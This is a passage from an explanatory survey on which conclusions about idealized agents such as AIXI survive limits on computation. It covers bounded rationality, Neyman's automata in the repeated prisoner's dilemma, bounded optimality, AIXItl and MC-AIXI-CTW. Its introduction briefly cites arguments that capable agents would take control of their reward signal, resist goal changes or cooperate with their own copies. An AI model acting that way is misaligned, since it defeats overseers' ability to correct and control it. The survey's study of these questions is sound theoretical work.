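# Which conclusions about idealized agents survive limits on computation

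## The ideal agent and the limits on real ones

An ideal agent has no limit on computation and always takes the action with the highest expected value. Much of the theory of rational choice concerns such agents, because assuming unlimited computation lets theorists study which action is best without explaining how an agent finds it. The most general example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and plans perfectly against all of them at once, but nobody can build it. Real agents, such as people, chess programs and language models, are bounded agents. They have limited time, memory and training data, so they may err in what they believe or choose.

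The gap between ideal and real agents matters because people draw conclusions about real machines from theorems about ideal ones. They argue, for example, that a capable enough agent would take control of its own reward signal, resist changes to its goals, or cooperate with copies of itself. Some of these arguments assume unlimited computation only for convenience, but others fail without it.

### Actions, percepts and value

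The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on AIXI-like agents, describes it as a loop. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For a robot, the actions are motor commands, the observations are camera and sensor data, and the reward might come from a human supervisor. All the actions and percepts so far make up the history.

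A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. The environment is a rule that gives probabilities over the next percept for every history and action. Textbook reinforcement learning usually also assumes that the latest percept contains everything the agent needs to know, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike assumes neither, so some mistakes can be permanent, such as a robot driving off a cliff.

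The agent wants a high total of rewards, but over an endless future that total may be infinite. Leike therefore multiplies the reward at step $k$ by a discount $\gamma_k$, chosen so that all the discounts add up to a finite number. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$, is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2}+\cdots}{\Gamma_t}\;\middle|\;h\right]$$

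Here $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discounts from step $t$ onward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the futures that this policy and this environment produce together. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the value. An optimal policy reaches the highest possible value after every history. An epsilon-optimal policy stays within a small amount, epsilon, of that value.

Discounting lets an agent approximate the value of a policy with less computation by ignoring the distant future. With discounts of $0.99^k$, rewards 459 or more steps ahead carry less than 1% of the total weight, so an agent that ignores them misjudges the value of any policy by at most 0.01.

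### Belief as a mixture

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. One that does not know it can hold a mixture, a weighted average of many candidate environments:

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu$$

The weights $w(\nu)$ start as the agent's prior. After each percept, the agent updates them by Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of candidates that assigned the percept a high probability and lowers the rest. The value of a policy in the mixture is then the weighted average of its values in the candidates.

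Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that the candidates should include every computable environment and that simpler ones should start with more weight. The universal prior gives each computable environment $\nu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, so each extra bit halves the weight. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) traces the inclusion of every candidate to Epicurus, who taught that one should discard no hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and the preference for simplicity to William of Ockham, who would pick the simplest.

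### AIXI in one line

AIXI is the agent that maximizes expected reward under the universal prior. In the version with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, Hutter writes its action at step $k$ as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program $q$ that, when the machine $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, prints exactly the observations and rewards the agent has already received, followed by one imagined continuation. Each such program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. The square bracket holds the total reward still to come in that continuation. To its left, sums and maxima alternate through each step to the end of the agent's life. Each sum averages over what the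 environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. The arg max at the front returns the action to take now.

The ideal agent needs no separate mechanism for learning, because any program that contradicts the history drops out of the last sum permanently. It also needs no separate mechanism for handling noise, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

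Suppose there are only two environments, whose programs have 3 and 5 bits. Their raw weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. The first action gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. The second gives 0.4 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. The agent therefore chooses the second action, although it is the worse choice in the environment that the agent thinks is four times as likely.

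With two steps to go instead of one, the margin grows. The second action reveals which environment is the true one, and the agent can then collect 0.5 in the first environment or 1 in the second, an average of 0.6. Trying the second action first is worth 1.12 in total, against 1.02 for leaving it until last. AIXI explores only because what it learns can increase its later reward. It places no value on novelty itself, and it stops exploring when it expects to learn nothing useful.

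The result also depends heavily on the choice of machine. On a machine where the second program had 6 bits instead of 5, its weight would fall to 1/9, the second action would be worth about 0.47 for a single step, and the first action would be better.

### From incomputable to learned

No program can carry out the formula, because its last sum is incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it to whatever accuracy one asks for. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs print the observed history. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may print the right symbols on the next step or run forever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether a program will halt.

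Some incomputable quantities can still be approximated. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a stream of answers that converges to it, even if there is no way to tell how close the current answer is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment for a preliminary answer. The question of whether a given program halts is limit computable. A procedure can start with the answer "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but however long it has stayed "no", the procedure cannot rule out a later switch to "yes".

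A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce approximations that only ever rise towards it. AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable because the total weight of the programs found to match can only grow as more programs run for longer. If a quantity is not limit computable, even a convergent approximation to it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal of this kind is useless as a guide to practical research. They proved that exact AIXI is not limit computable, but that an epsilon-optimal version of it is.

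If a quantity is computable, a program can approximate it to any chosen accuracy. The program raises a lower bound and lowers an upper bound until the two are close enough, then halts and reports an answer with a known maximum error.

A computable agent can still be far too slow to use. With the earlier 459-step horizon and only two actions and two possible percepts at each step, an exhaustive search would have to consider $4^{459}$ futures, or about $10^{276}$. Cleverer methods help in some environments but provably not in others, and Leike and Hutter list the known results. If the agent sees the full state of its environment, planning time grows only polynomially with the number of states. If part of the state is hidden, deciding whether some policy beats a given score is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. If the horizon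 is also unbounded, planning is undecidable.

The last kind of limit applies to agents whose behaviour comes from training on finite data rather than direct programming. Such a system may run fast without any guarantee about which function it has learned. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, argue in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that pretraining a large model on internet text can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of Solomonoff's ideal, which improves with scale. On this view, the network provides the mixture used for prediction, but planning has to come from something else. They call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they leave open to what extent, if any, current agents plan.

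### What a wrong belief costs

To say how good an approximate belief is, one needs a measure of the distance between two probability models. The standard one is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures, in bits, how much worse the model $Q$ predicts data from $P$ than $P$ itself does. Equivalently, it is the extra storage that a compressor built for $Q$ needs, on average, for data from $P$. It is zero when the two models agree and infinite if $Q$ rules out something that $P$ can produce. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change its value.

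If the true environment has prior weight $w$ in a mixture, the mixture gives every outcome at least $w$ times its true probability, so the divergence over the agent's whole future is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. In the two-environment case, this bound is 0.32 bits if the first environment is the true one and 2.32 bits if the second is. Under the universal prior, the bound is at most the length of the environment's shortest program, so if an environment has a 1,000-bit program, the agent's total prediction error is at most 1,000 bits.

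A bound on prediction error in bits also bounds errors about reward. Two lemmas in Leike's thesis together imply that, when rewards are scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, two models of the environment disagree about the value of a policy by at most the square root of half the divergence between them. A divergence of 0.02 bits therefore means an error of at most 0.1 in value. This divergence covers only the histories that one policy produces, so an agent can accurately judge the policy it follows and still be badly wrong about actions it has never tried.

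All of this assumes that the agent's belief is realizable, meaning that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Game theorists say that such a belief contains a grain of truth. Leike calls the assumption rather weak for AIXI, whose hypotheses include everything computable. For an agent with room for a few million parameters, it is strong and almost certainly false.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what can go wrong when the truth is not among a Bayesian agent's hypotheses. The agent still predicts nearly as well as the best of its hypotheses, but its probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily wrong, and its beliefs may never settle. For example, suppose an agent watches a fair coin being tossed and considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.6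 or that it has probability 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds between them by 1.5, and each tail divides the odds by 1.5. The agent will become almost certain of one hypothesis, then almost certain of the other, and will keep switching for as long as the coin is tossed. More computing power would not help, but adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair would.

### Small agents and agents on the inside

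Unlike real agents, AIXI also stands outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) therefore call it a Cartesian dualist in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It is like a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not expect the game to change them. Real agents are embedded, meaning that they are part of their environment, which can therefore read, predict or alter them.

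People often treat the two differences as one, partly because of the word "unbounded". The Alignment Forum's entry on *unbounded analysis* distinguishes unlimited computing power from what it calls unrealism, which covers agents that know their environment perfectly, can simulate all of it, or take turns with it.

The clearest case for keeping them apart comes from Wyeth's July 2025 post, *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, which describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. According to Wyeth, if AIXI controlled the robot, it would never learn to stay out of those rooms. AIXI plans its own actions but does not predict them, so it would keep going back in with a plan to behave properly this time. AIXI already has infinite computing power, but it has no hypothesis in which radiation can change its own choices.

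Having a body does not always cause this trouble. Nate Soares had earlier proposed a game in which a box of prizes destroys itself if it senses heat from an agent that is calculating too hard. He argued that AIXI could not handle the game because it does not know that it runs on hardware. Wyeth thinks this is a poor example, because an approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware runs would learn from experience that heavy calculations are followed by heat, just as it learns any other regularity. Such an agent would miss the damage only when the environment bypasses its actions and changes the decision itself.

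The two limits can occur separately or together:

| | Outside its environment | Part of its environment |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing | AIXI | Reflective AIXI |
| Limited computing | A chess program | A robot at a disaster site |

Reflective AIXI is a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses cannot, because they cover only computable environments, and neither AIXI nor a world containing a second AIXI is computable. In more recent work, such as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025), the agent holds joint beliefs about itself and its environment.

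Wyeth concedes that the upper right corner of the table, which covers unlimited embedded agents, is odd. If a universe has finite computing power, everything inside it does too, so a theory of such agents risks being a "theory of nothing". We can imagine the agent and the universe both growing without limit, but the result may depend on which grows faster.

The usual defence of studying agents that nobody can run, given in the entry on *unbounded analysis*, is that a problem we cannot solve with infinite computing power is certainly out of reach with less. Its example is Edgar Allan Poe trying to write a chess program before he has thought of a search tree. A faster machine would not have helped him. Demski and Garrabrant accept this defence up to a point. They agree that an ideal can teach us a good deal about a real agent that does roughly the same thing less well. But they worry that embedded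 agents also face problems of a different kind, which the idealization removes along with the limits.

### Four verdicts

When a bounded agent replaces the ideal one, four things can happen to a conclusion, and the two-environment case has examples of all four. A bounded agent with time to run only the 3-bit program believes only in the first environment, compares 0.5 with 0.4, and takes the first action.

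A conclusion carries over if it also holds for the bounded agent, with no loss or added assumption. "The agent takes the action that is best by its own beliefs" is true of both agents. A conclusion carries over with a measurable loss if it holds up to a quantifiable shortfall in reward, bits or time. "The agent gets the highest expected reward on a single decision" is an example, since the bounded agent's expected reward is 0.02 below the highest. A conclusion needs an added assumption if it fails for the bounded agent in general but holds under a condition that the ideal agent did not require. "After its first step, the agent acts as well as anyone could who knew the true environment" holds for the ideal agent in either environment, but for the bounded agent only if the shorter program is the true one. A conclusion reverses if the bounded agent does the opposite. For example, the ideal agent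 tries the second action, but the bounded agent never does.

So two statements about the same agent can receive different verdicts. Values tend to degrade gradually under approximation, but a difference of 0.02 can change the agent's choice, because the arg max switches actions as soon as their ranking changes.

A small loss can also grow over time. The first action yields 0.5 in both environments, so the bounded agent never sees evidence that it is wrong. Over ten steps, the ideal agent's expected total is 5.92 and the bounded agent's is 5, and the gap widens by 0.1 with each further step.

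## 1955–1995: Rational choice with limited time and memory

Calling the bounded agent's choice a loss means comparing it with the choice of an agent that has unlimited time to think. Economists were disputing that standard decades before AIXI. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, ranks every outcome and can always work out which option is best. Simon found no evidence that people perform such calculations when choices are at all complex. He wanted the definition of rational choice to treat limits on calculation as constraints, just as an animal's top speed constrains its options.

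Simon's own suggestion was to stop looking once an option is good enough. Someone selling a house might set an acceptable price of $15,000, which psychologists call an aspiration level, and take the first offer above it without working out whether a better one will come. A chess player can similarly look for a move that leads to a clearly won position and ignore lines of play that have no bearing on it. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations, and he had to examine fewer than 100.

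A rule like this saves a lot of thought, but not necessarily the right amount. Another threshold or search method might give better results for the same effort.

### The cost of thinking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on this difficulty. Savage wrote in 1967 that a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi has to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. If the prize is $10, a blind guess is worth $1 because it is right one time in ten, and computing the digit pays only if it costs less than $9. Savage wanted a theory that could allow for such costs but suspected that it would lead to paradox.

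In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good named the two standards. Type I rationality is the standard for the ideal agent, for which thinking is free. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II agent guesses the digit whenever computing it would cost more than $9.

Deciding how much to think also takes thought. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), use chess to illustrate the problem. If there is a time limit for each move, a type II player examines the positions that lead it to the best move any search could find in that time. But picking out those positions can be harder than choosing the move. Good proposed a nearly practical procedure for chess, but it was far from optimal. If type II rationality must hold for every decision, real agents cannot meet that standard either.

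### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists found a way around this by letting players choose a whole program in advance. Their test case was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. One player's payoffs might be:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

A player always scores one point more by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play exactly ten rounds and both know it. In round 10 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 9 can change that, so they defect in round 9 too, and so on back to round 1. For unbounded players, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone) leads to defection in all ten rounds. Each player gets 10 points but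 would have gotten 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that limits on memory can lead players to cooperate, even if both still maximize their own payoffs. In Neyman's model, each player picks a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move then determines the next state. There are only 64 ways to build a two-state machine, whereas there are $2^{1023}$ full strategies for ten rounds, because a full strategy specifies a move after each of 1,023 possible sequences of the other player's moves.

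One of those 64 machines cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If both players pick it, they cooperate throughout and get 30 points each. Now suppose one of them switches to a machine that first defects in round $t$. It collects 3 points in each earlier round, 4 in round $t$ and at most 1 in each later round, for a total of at most

$$3(t-1)+4+(10-t)=2t+11$$

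That is 29 points for $t=9$ and 31 for $t=10$. The only profitable change is therefore to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which takes a machine with ten states. The other player cooperates every time, so the machine's input never varies. A machine with fewer than ten states must therefore return to an earlier state by round 10 and repeat its earlier moves, all of them cooperative. So if each player has at least two states and fewer than ten, neither can gain by switching, and cooperation is an equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the general version, for a game of $N$ rounds and machines with at least 2 and fewer than $N$ states.

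Unbounded players cannot sustain cooperation in any round, but players with small memories can sustain it in every round. They may not do so, because a pair of machines that always defect is still an equilibrium. Extra memory can also hurt. A tenth state gains a player one point, but once both players have one, they can no longer sustain cooperation in every round.

Players can come close to full cooperation even when their machines are large enough to count the rounds. Neyman's later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, restates the 1985 theorem for a much wider range of sizes. For any whole number $k$, if the game is long enough and both machines have between $N^{1/k}$ and $N^k$ states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within $1/k$ of the cooperative one. For $k=10$, that means within 0.1 of 3 points a round. Many of these machines have room for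 a counter, so in the equilibrium the players choose their machines at random, and the play gives the spare states other tasks. But according to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, another survey, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1994 that constant defection is the only equilibrium once both machines have at least $2^{N-1}$ states, which is 512 for ten rounds.

Players can cooperate even when only one of them is bounded. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) considers a game in which only one player loses points for using memory. In one equilibrium, that player uses tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The other player cooperates until the last round and then defects. With the payoffs above, the tit-for-tat player gets 27 points before any deduction for memory and the other player gets 31, so the unbounded player also gains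 from the partner's limits.

Neyman's machines respond only to each other's moves, whereas later work considers programs that can read each other's source code. The machines have little memory, but Neyman places no limit on the reasoning players use to choose them.

### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian regard Neyman's theorem as an early example of what they call bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. Their definition starts from a machine $M$, such as a particular computer, and a class of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with probabilities attached. Each program $l$ that can run on $M$ has an expected value $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$, which takes into account everything that happens while the program is still calculating. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

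$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run. The ideal agent also maximizes, but over all possible policies, including those that no program could carry out in time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will eventually find the best move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on the clock. A bounded optimal program always exists, because the definition compares only programs that $M$ can run.

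In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures that each recommend an action. The procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their recommendations are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it arrives, the agent acts on the best recommendation it has, or gets nothing if no procedure has finished.

A program that approximates the ideal choice more closely can be worse for the machine. The 7-second procedure comes closest to the ideal choice, but it finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so running it alone is worth 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes half the time and is worth 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is also worth 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

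Russell and Subramanian suspected that this problem goes beyond poor timing. AI researchers usually designed a program that would choose correctly given unlimited time, then tried to speed it up. But the best program for a real machine may have quite a different design, in which case speeding up the first program wouldn't produce anything close to it. They called this an unproven belief.

They tested the definition on a simulated mail sorter. A machine reads the address on each letter and must send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. It can use any of 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and slower networks are more accurate. An existing sorter used a single network. The bounded-optimal program runs several, from fast to slow, and uses the best answer it has when the next letter is about to arrive. Both designs worked best at about six letters a minute, and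 at that rate the sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. Running a fast network first reduces the number of letters the machine has to reject. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

### Faster machines and unknown deadlines

A strict optimum of this kind is fragile, since a slightly faster chip may favour a different program. Computer scientists meet the same problem when they compare algorithms, and they usually ignore constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its worst-case form, a program $l$ meets the standard if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every complexity $n$ greater than $n_0$,

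$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ge V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})$$

Here $V^*$ is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine running $k$ times as fast or, in a version for memory, with $k$ times as much memory. Such a program does at least as well as any rival in all sufficiently complex environments, provided it gets a machine $k$ times faster. If $k$ is 4, an engineer can buy a machine that is fast enough, but if $k$ is a billion, the guarantee has no practical use.

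The looser standard lets a single program handle deadlines its designer does not know. The program works through time slots of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and in each slot it runs the best program for a deadline of that length. If the real deadline is $T$, the first slot at least as long as $T$ is shorter than $2T$, and the slots up to and including it total less than $4T$. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes that slot before the deadline. If the programs in the slots are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the 4 is multiplied by the largest of their constants.

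With the three procedures above, the universal program runs nothing in the first slot, the 2-second procedure in the next two, and the 7-second procedure in the fourth. On the original machine the program is worth 0.16, well below 0.25. On a machine four times as fast it is worth 0.55, compared with 0.58 for a program designed for that machine and deadline.

The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a warning announces the deadline, it stops then. If there is no deadline but each second of computation lowers the utility of the result, someone has to give the program an aspiration level, much like Simon's house price. Russell and Subramanian do not address deadlines that arrive without warning.

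### Finding the program

The definition specifies what makes a program best but not how to find one. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian had not identified it.

The mail sorter is manageable because a program is only a sequence of ready-made networks whose speed and accuracy the designer already knows. The best order is from least to most accurate, which leaves $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, possible sequences drawn from 40 networks. A method that builds up the best sequence step by step needs only about a million operations. If the designer has to learn the procedures from examples, the error is still bounded. If each learned procedure is within 0.03 of the best one with the same running time, and the estimate of its value is off by at most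 0.01, the resulting program is within $0.03+2\times0.01=0.05$ of the best. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen program and underrate a better one.

None of this helps much with programs in general. Bounded optimality accounts for the agent's computation but not the designer's. That seems reasonable for an engineer who spends a year on a mail sorter, but less so for an agent that has to improve its own program while it acts.

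In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) examines this second case using what he calls work-bounded agents. Like AIXI*tl*, Hutter's variant of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, these agents have a computation budget. They also keep the products of earlier work, such as programs, learned parameters and unfinished calculations, and they use part of their budget to choose what to compute. Sunehag points out that AIXI's definition leaves out the computation saved by reusing results, which doesn't matter to an agent with unlimited computation. A work-bounded agent may benefit from using some of its budget now to build a tool that helps only with later tasks.

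Sunehag measures an agent's "grasp" of a task by the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed allowance of outside information. The allowance matters because information can replace work. Suppose an agent searches for a 20-bit password by trying the candidates in order, and the password is the last one. Without help it needs 1,048,576 tries. Each leading bit it is given halves that number, so with ten bits it needs 1,024.

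A better program can save work without any hint. In another of Sunehag's examples, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell adds the value of its right-hand neighbour to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Simulating the row to find one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, as 1,024 is, the answer is the cell's starting value plus that of the cell that many places to its right. A short program can scan the row once and add the two. This fits Russell and Subramanian's suspicion, since speeding up the simulation would never produce the shortcut.

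Sunehag gives a way to find work-saving programs for a fixed set of training tasks whose answers a computer can check. The method tries every program up to a chosen length, running each alongside a brute-force search that is certain to find an answer eventually, and keeps the program that needs the least work in total. On those tasks, this program never needs more work than brute force alone. But there are about $2.5\times10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 bits, and a program that saves work on the training tasks may save none on a new task.

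## 2000–2012: From AIXI to programs that run

AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, also searches over all short programs. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) limited the candidate programs to $l$ bits in length and $t$ steps of computing per cycle, where a cycle is one action and the percept that follows. Ten years later, Joel Veness and colleagues instead shrank AIXI's mixture to a size that an ordinary workstation could handle.

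### Programs that rate themselves

The obvious way to limit AIXI is to restrict its mixture to environments that an $l$-bit program can compute in time $t$, and have the agent plan exhaustively against that mixture. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calculated that this takes about $2^l$ times as long as planning exhaustively against one known environment. At chess, such an agent would beat any program that searches every line of play with $1/2^l$ as much time, but programs of that kind play very badly.

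Hutter therefore put the limits on the agents instead. Each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action together with a rating, which is a number standing for the total reward the program will collect from then on. AIXI*tl* works as follows:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
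2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for at most $t$ steps. If a program has not finished by then, set its rating to zero and its action to anything.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and go back to step 3.

The proofs are there because any program could otherwise win by printing a huge number. A program $p$ never overrates itself if its rating $w^p$ satisfies

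$$w^p(h)\le V_\xi^p(h)\quad\text{for every history }h$$

where $V_\xi^p(h)$ is the reward that $p$ can expect under the universal prior. That value is incomputable, but a program needs only a lower bound on it. It can spend a fixed time finding environments that match the history, add up the weighted rewards they would give, and report the sum so far. If no reward is negative, further searching can only raise the sum, so the program provably never overrates itself. With more time, ratings of this kind come as close as one likes to the best achievable value.

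Hutter proved that, after every history, AIXI*tl*'s rating is at least as high as that of any program that has at most $l$ bits, takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that it never overrates itself. AIXI*tl* takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle, plus on the order of $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps for a one-time proof search.

If $l$ is 100 bits and $t$ is one second, a single processor needs about $4\times10^{22}$ years for each action. The proof search takes far longer, about $10^{307}$ steps for proofs of 1,000 bits, because a proof is typically much longer than the program it is about. In 2000, Hutter thought a direct implementation might still work in toy environments such as the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike a bounded-optimal program, AIXI*tl* is only guaranteed to match programs that use a tiny fraction of its time.

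Code-breaking shows how much AIXI relies on unlimited computation. Given a public key, AIXI needs very little experience to learn to read messages encrypted with it, because "factor the key, then decrypt" is a short program. That program takes an extremely long time to run, but AIXI's definition ignores running time. AIXI*tl* could in theory factor the key once, during its preparation, but Hutter notes that no practical preparation time would be long enough.

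### What the ratings leave out

The theorem compares ratings, and a high rating does not always lead to a high reward. Suppose two cycles remain, and program A would collect 1 now and 9 in the next cycle. The rule forbids only overrating, so A can rate itself at 10 in the first cycle but only 2 in the second. Program B rates itself at 3 in the second cycle and would collect 3. AIXI*tl* follows A in the first cycle and B in the second, so it collects 4 instead of the 10 it would have collected by staying with A.

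Requiring provable ratings also excludes many good programs. A chess program may choose excellent moves without any way to calculate how much reward they guarantee under the universal prior. It can safely rate itself at zero, but then AIXI*tl* will select any program with a positive rating over it, however weakly that program plays. Hutter doubted that a complex program could find good actions without some way of justifying them, but conceded that turning the justification into a reward bound might take too long. Other programs never overrate themselves, but the shortest proof of this is longer than $l_P$ bits or does not exist.

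A candidate must also be able to take over from the others. Chess players often find it hard to continue someone else's game, and a program that follows its own strategy well may be bad at continuing another program's. This matters less between games, when a better player can start from the beginning.

In return, proofs can save computing time. A short program for the digits of pi may be slower than a longer one, but the universal prior gives the short program most of the weight. A proof that the two are equivalent lets a candidate include that weight in its rating without running the slow program.

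In his 2000 report, Hutter states that AIXI*tl* converges to AIXI's behaviour as the limits grow. In the 2007 account, he says only that he expects this "in some sense". One difficulty is that when two actions have exactly the same value, better approximations may keep changing which one is ahead, so the choice never settles. Leike and Hutter later proved that exact AIXI is not limit computable, and gave such ties as one of the reasons.

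*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) gives a way to break the ties. Katayama models environments as programs of any length, written in languages in which every program halts. A computer can then calculate the value of each action to any chosen precision, but comparing two exactly equal values would still take forever. Choosing the last digits of the prior weights at random gives exact ties probability 0, so with probability 1 the agent can choose an action. The title's comparison with AIXI*tl* is loose, because Katayama's programs are models of the environment and Hutter's are candidate agents. The result also concerns only what a computer can calculate, and does not make the calculation fast.

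### A mixture small enough to add up

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues approximated AIXI's learning and planning separately. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the mixture over all programs with one over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the history from the bits just before it.

One such tree uses only the last bit if that bit is 1, and the last two bits if it is 0. Each case is a leaf of the tree and keeps its own count of what came next. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, a leaf gives the next bit a probability of

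$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1. Simpler trees start with more weight. A tree whose description takes $\Gamma$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$, just as short programs do under the universal prior.

There are 26 trees that look back at most three bits and 458,330 that look back at most five. Veness and colleagues let their agent look back between 32 and 96 bits, so it could never have gone through the trees one by one. Context-tree weighting (the CTW in the name) gets the exact weighted sum without doing so. It stores one large tree containing all the smaller ones and calculates a weighted probability $P_n$ at each node $n$, starting from the leaves:

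$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}P_{n1}$$

Here $\mathrm{KT}_n$ is the probability of the bits seen at node $n$ if the tree stops there, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the weighted probabilities of its two branches. At the deepest level, the weighted probability is just $\mathrm{KT}_n$. The value at the root is the whole mixture's probability for the history. A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so update time is proportional to the depth.

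Suppose the trees can use at most the previous bit, and the history is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The first bit serves as context, leaving four to predict. A tree that uses no earlier bits gives those four a probability of 0.023, while a tree that uses the previous bit gives them 0.141, six times as much. The two trees started with equal weights, so the second now has a weight of 6/7. The probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.5 under the first tree, 0.83 under the second, and 0.79 under the mixture.

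To use this method for an agent, Veness and colleagues encode actions, observations and rewards as bits. The trees can use the action bits as context but do not have to predict them. Each bit of the observation and reward has its own mixture.

### Planning by sampling

Exhaustive planning would still be far too slow. In the Pac-Man game described below, an action and a percept take 26 bits, so looking four moves ahead means considering up to $2^{104}$ futures, or about $2\times10^{31}$. MC-AIXI-CTW samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had worked well in computer Go. It repeatedly simulates a future, drawing each percept from the mixture, and records the total reward. When time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average reward.

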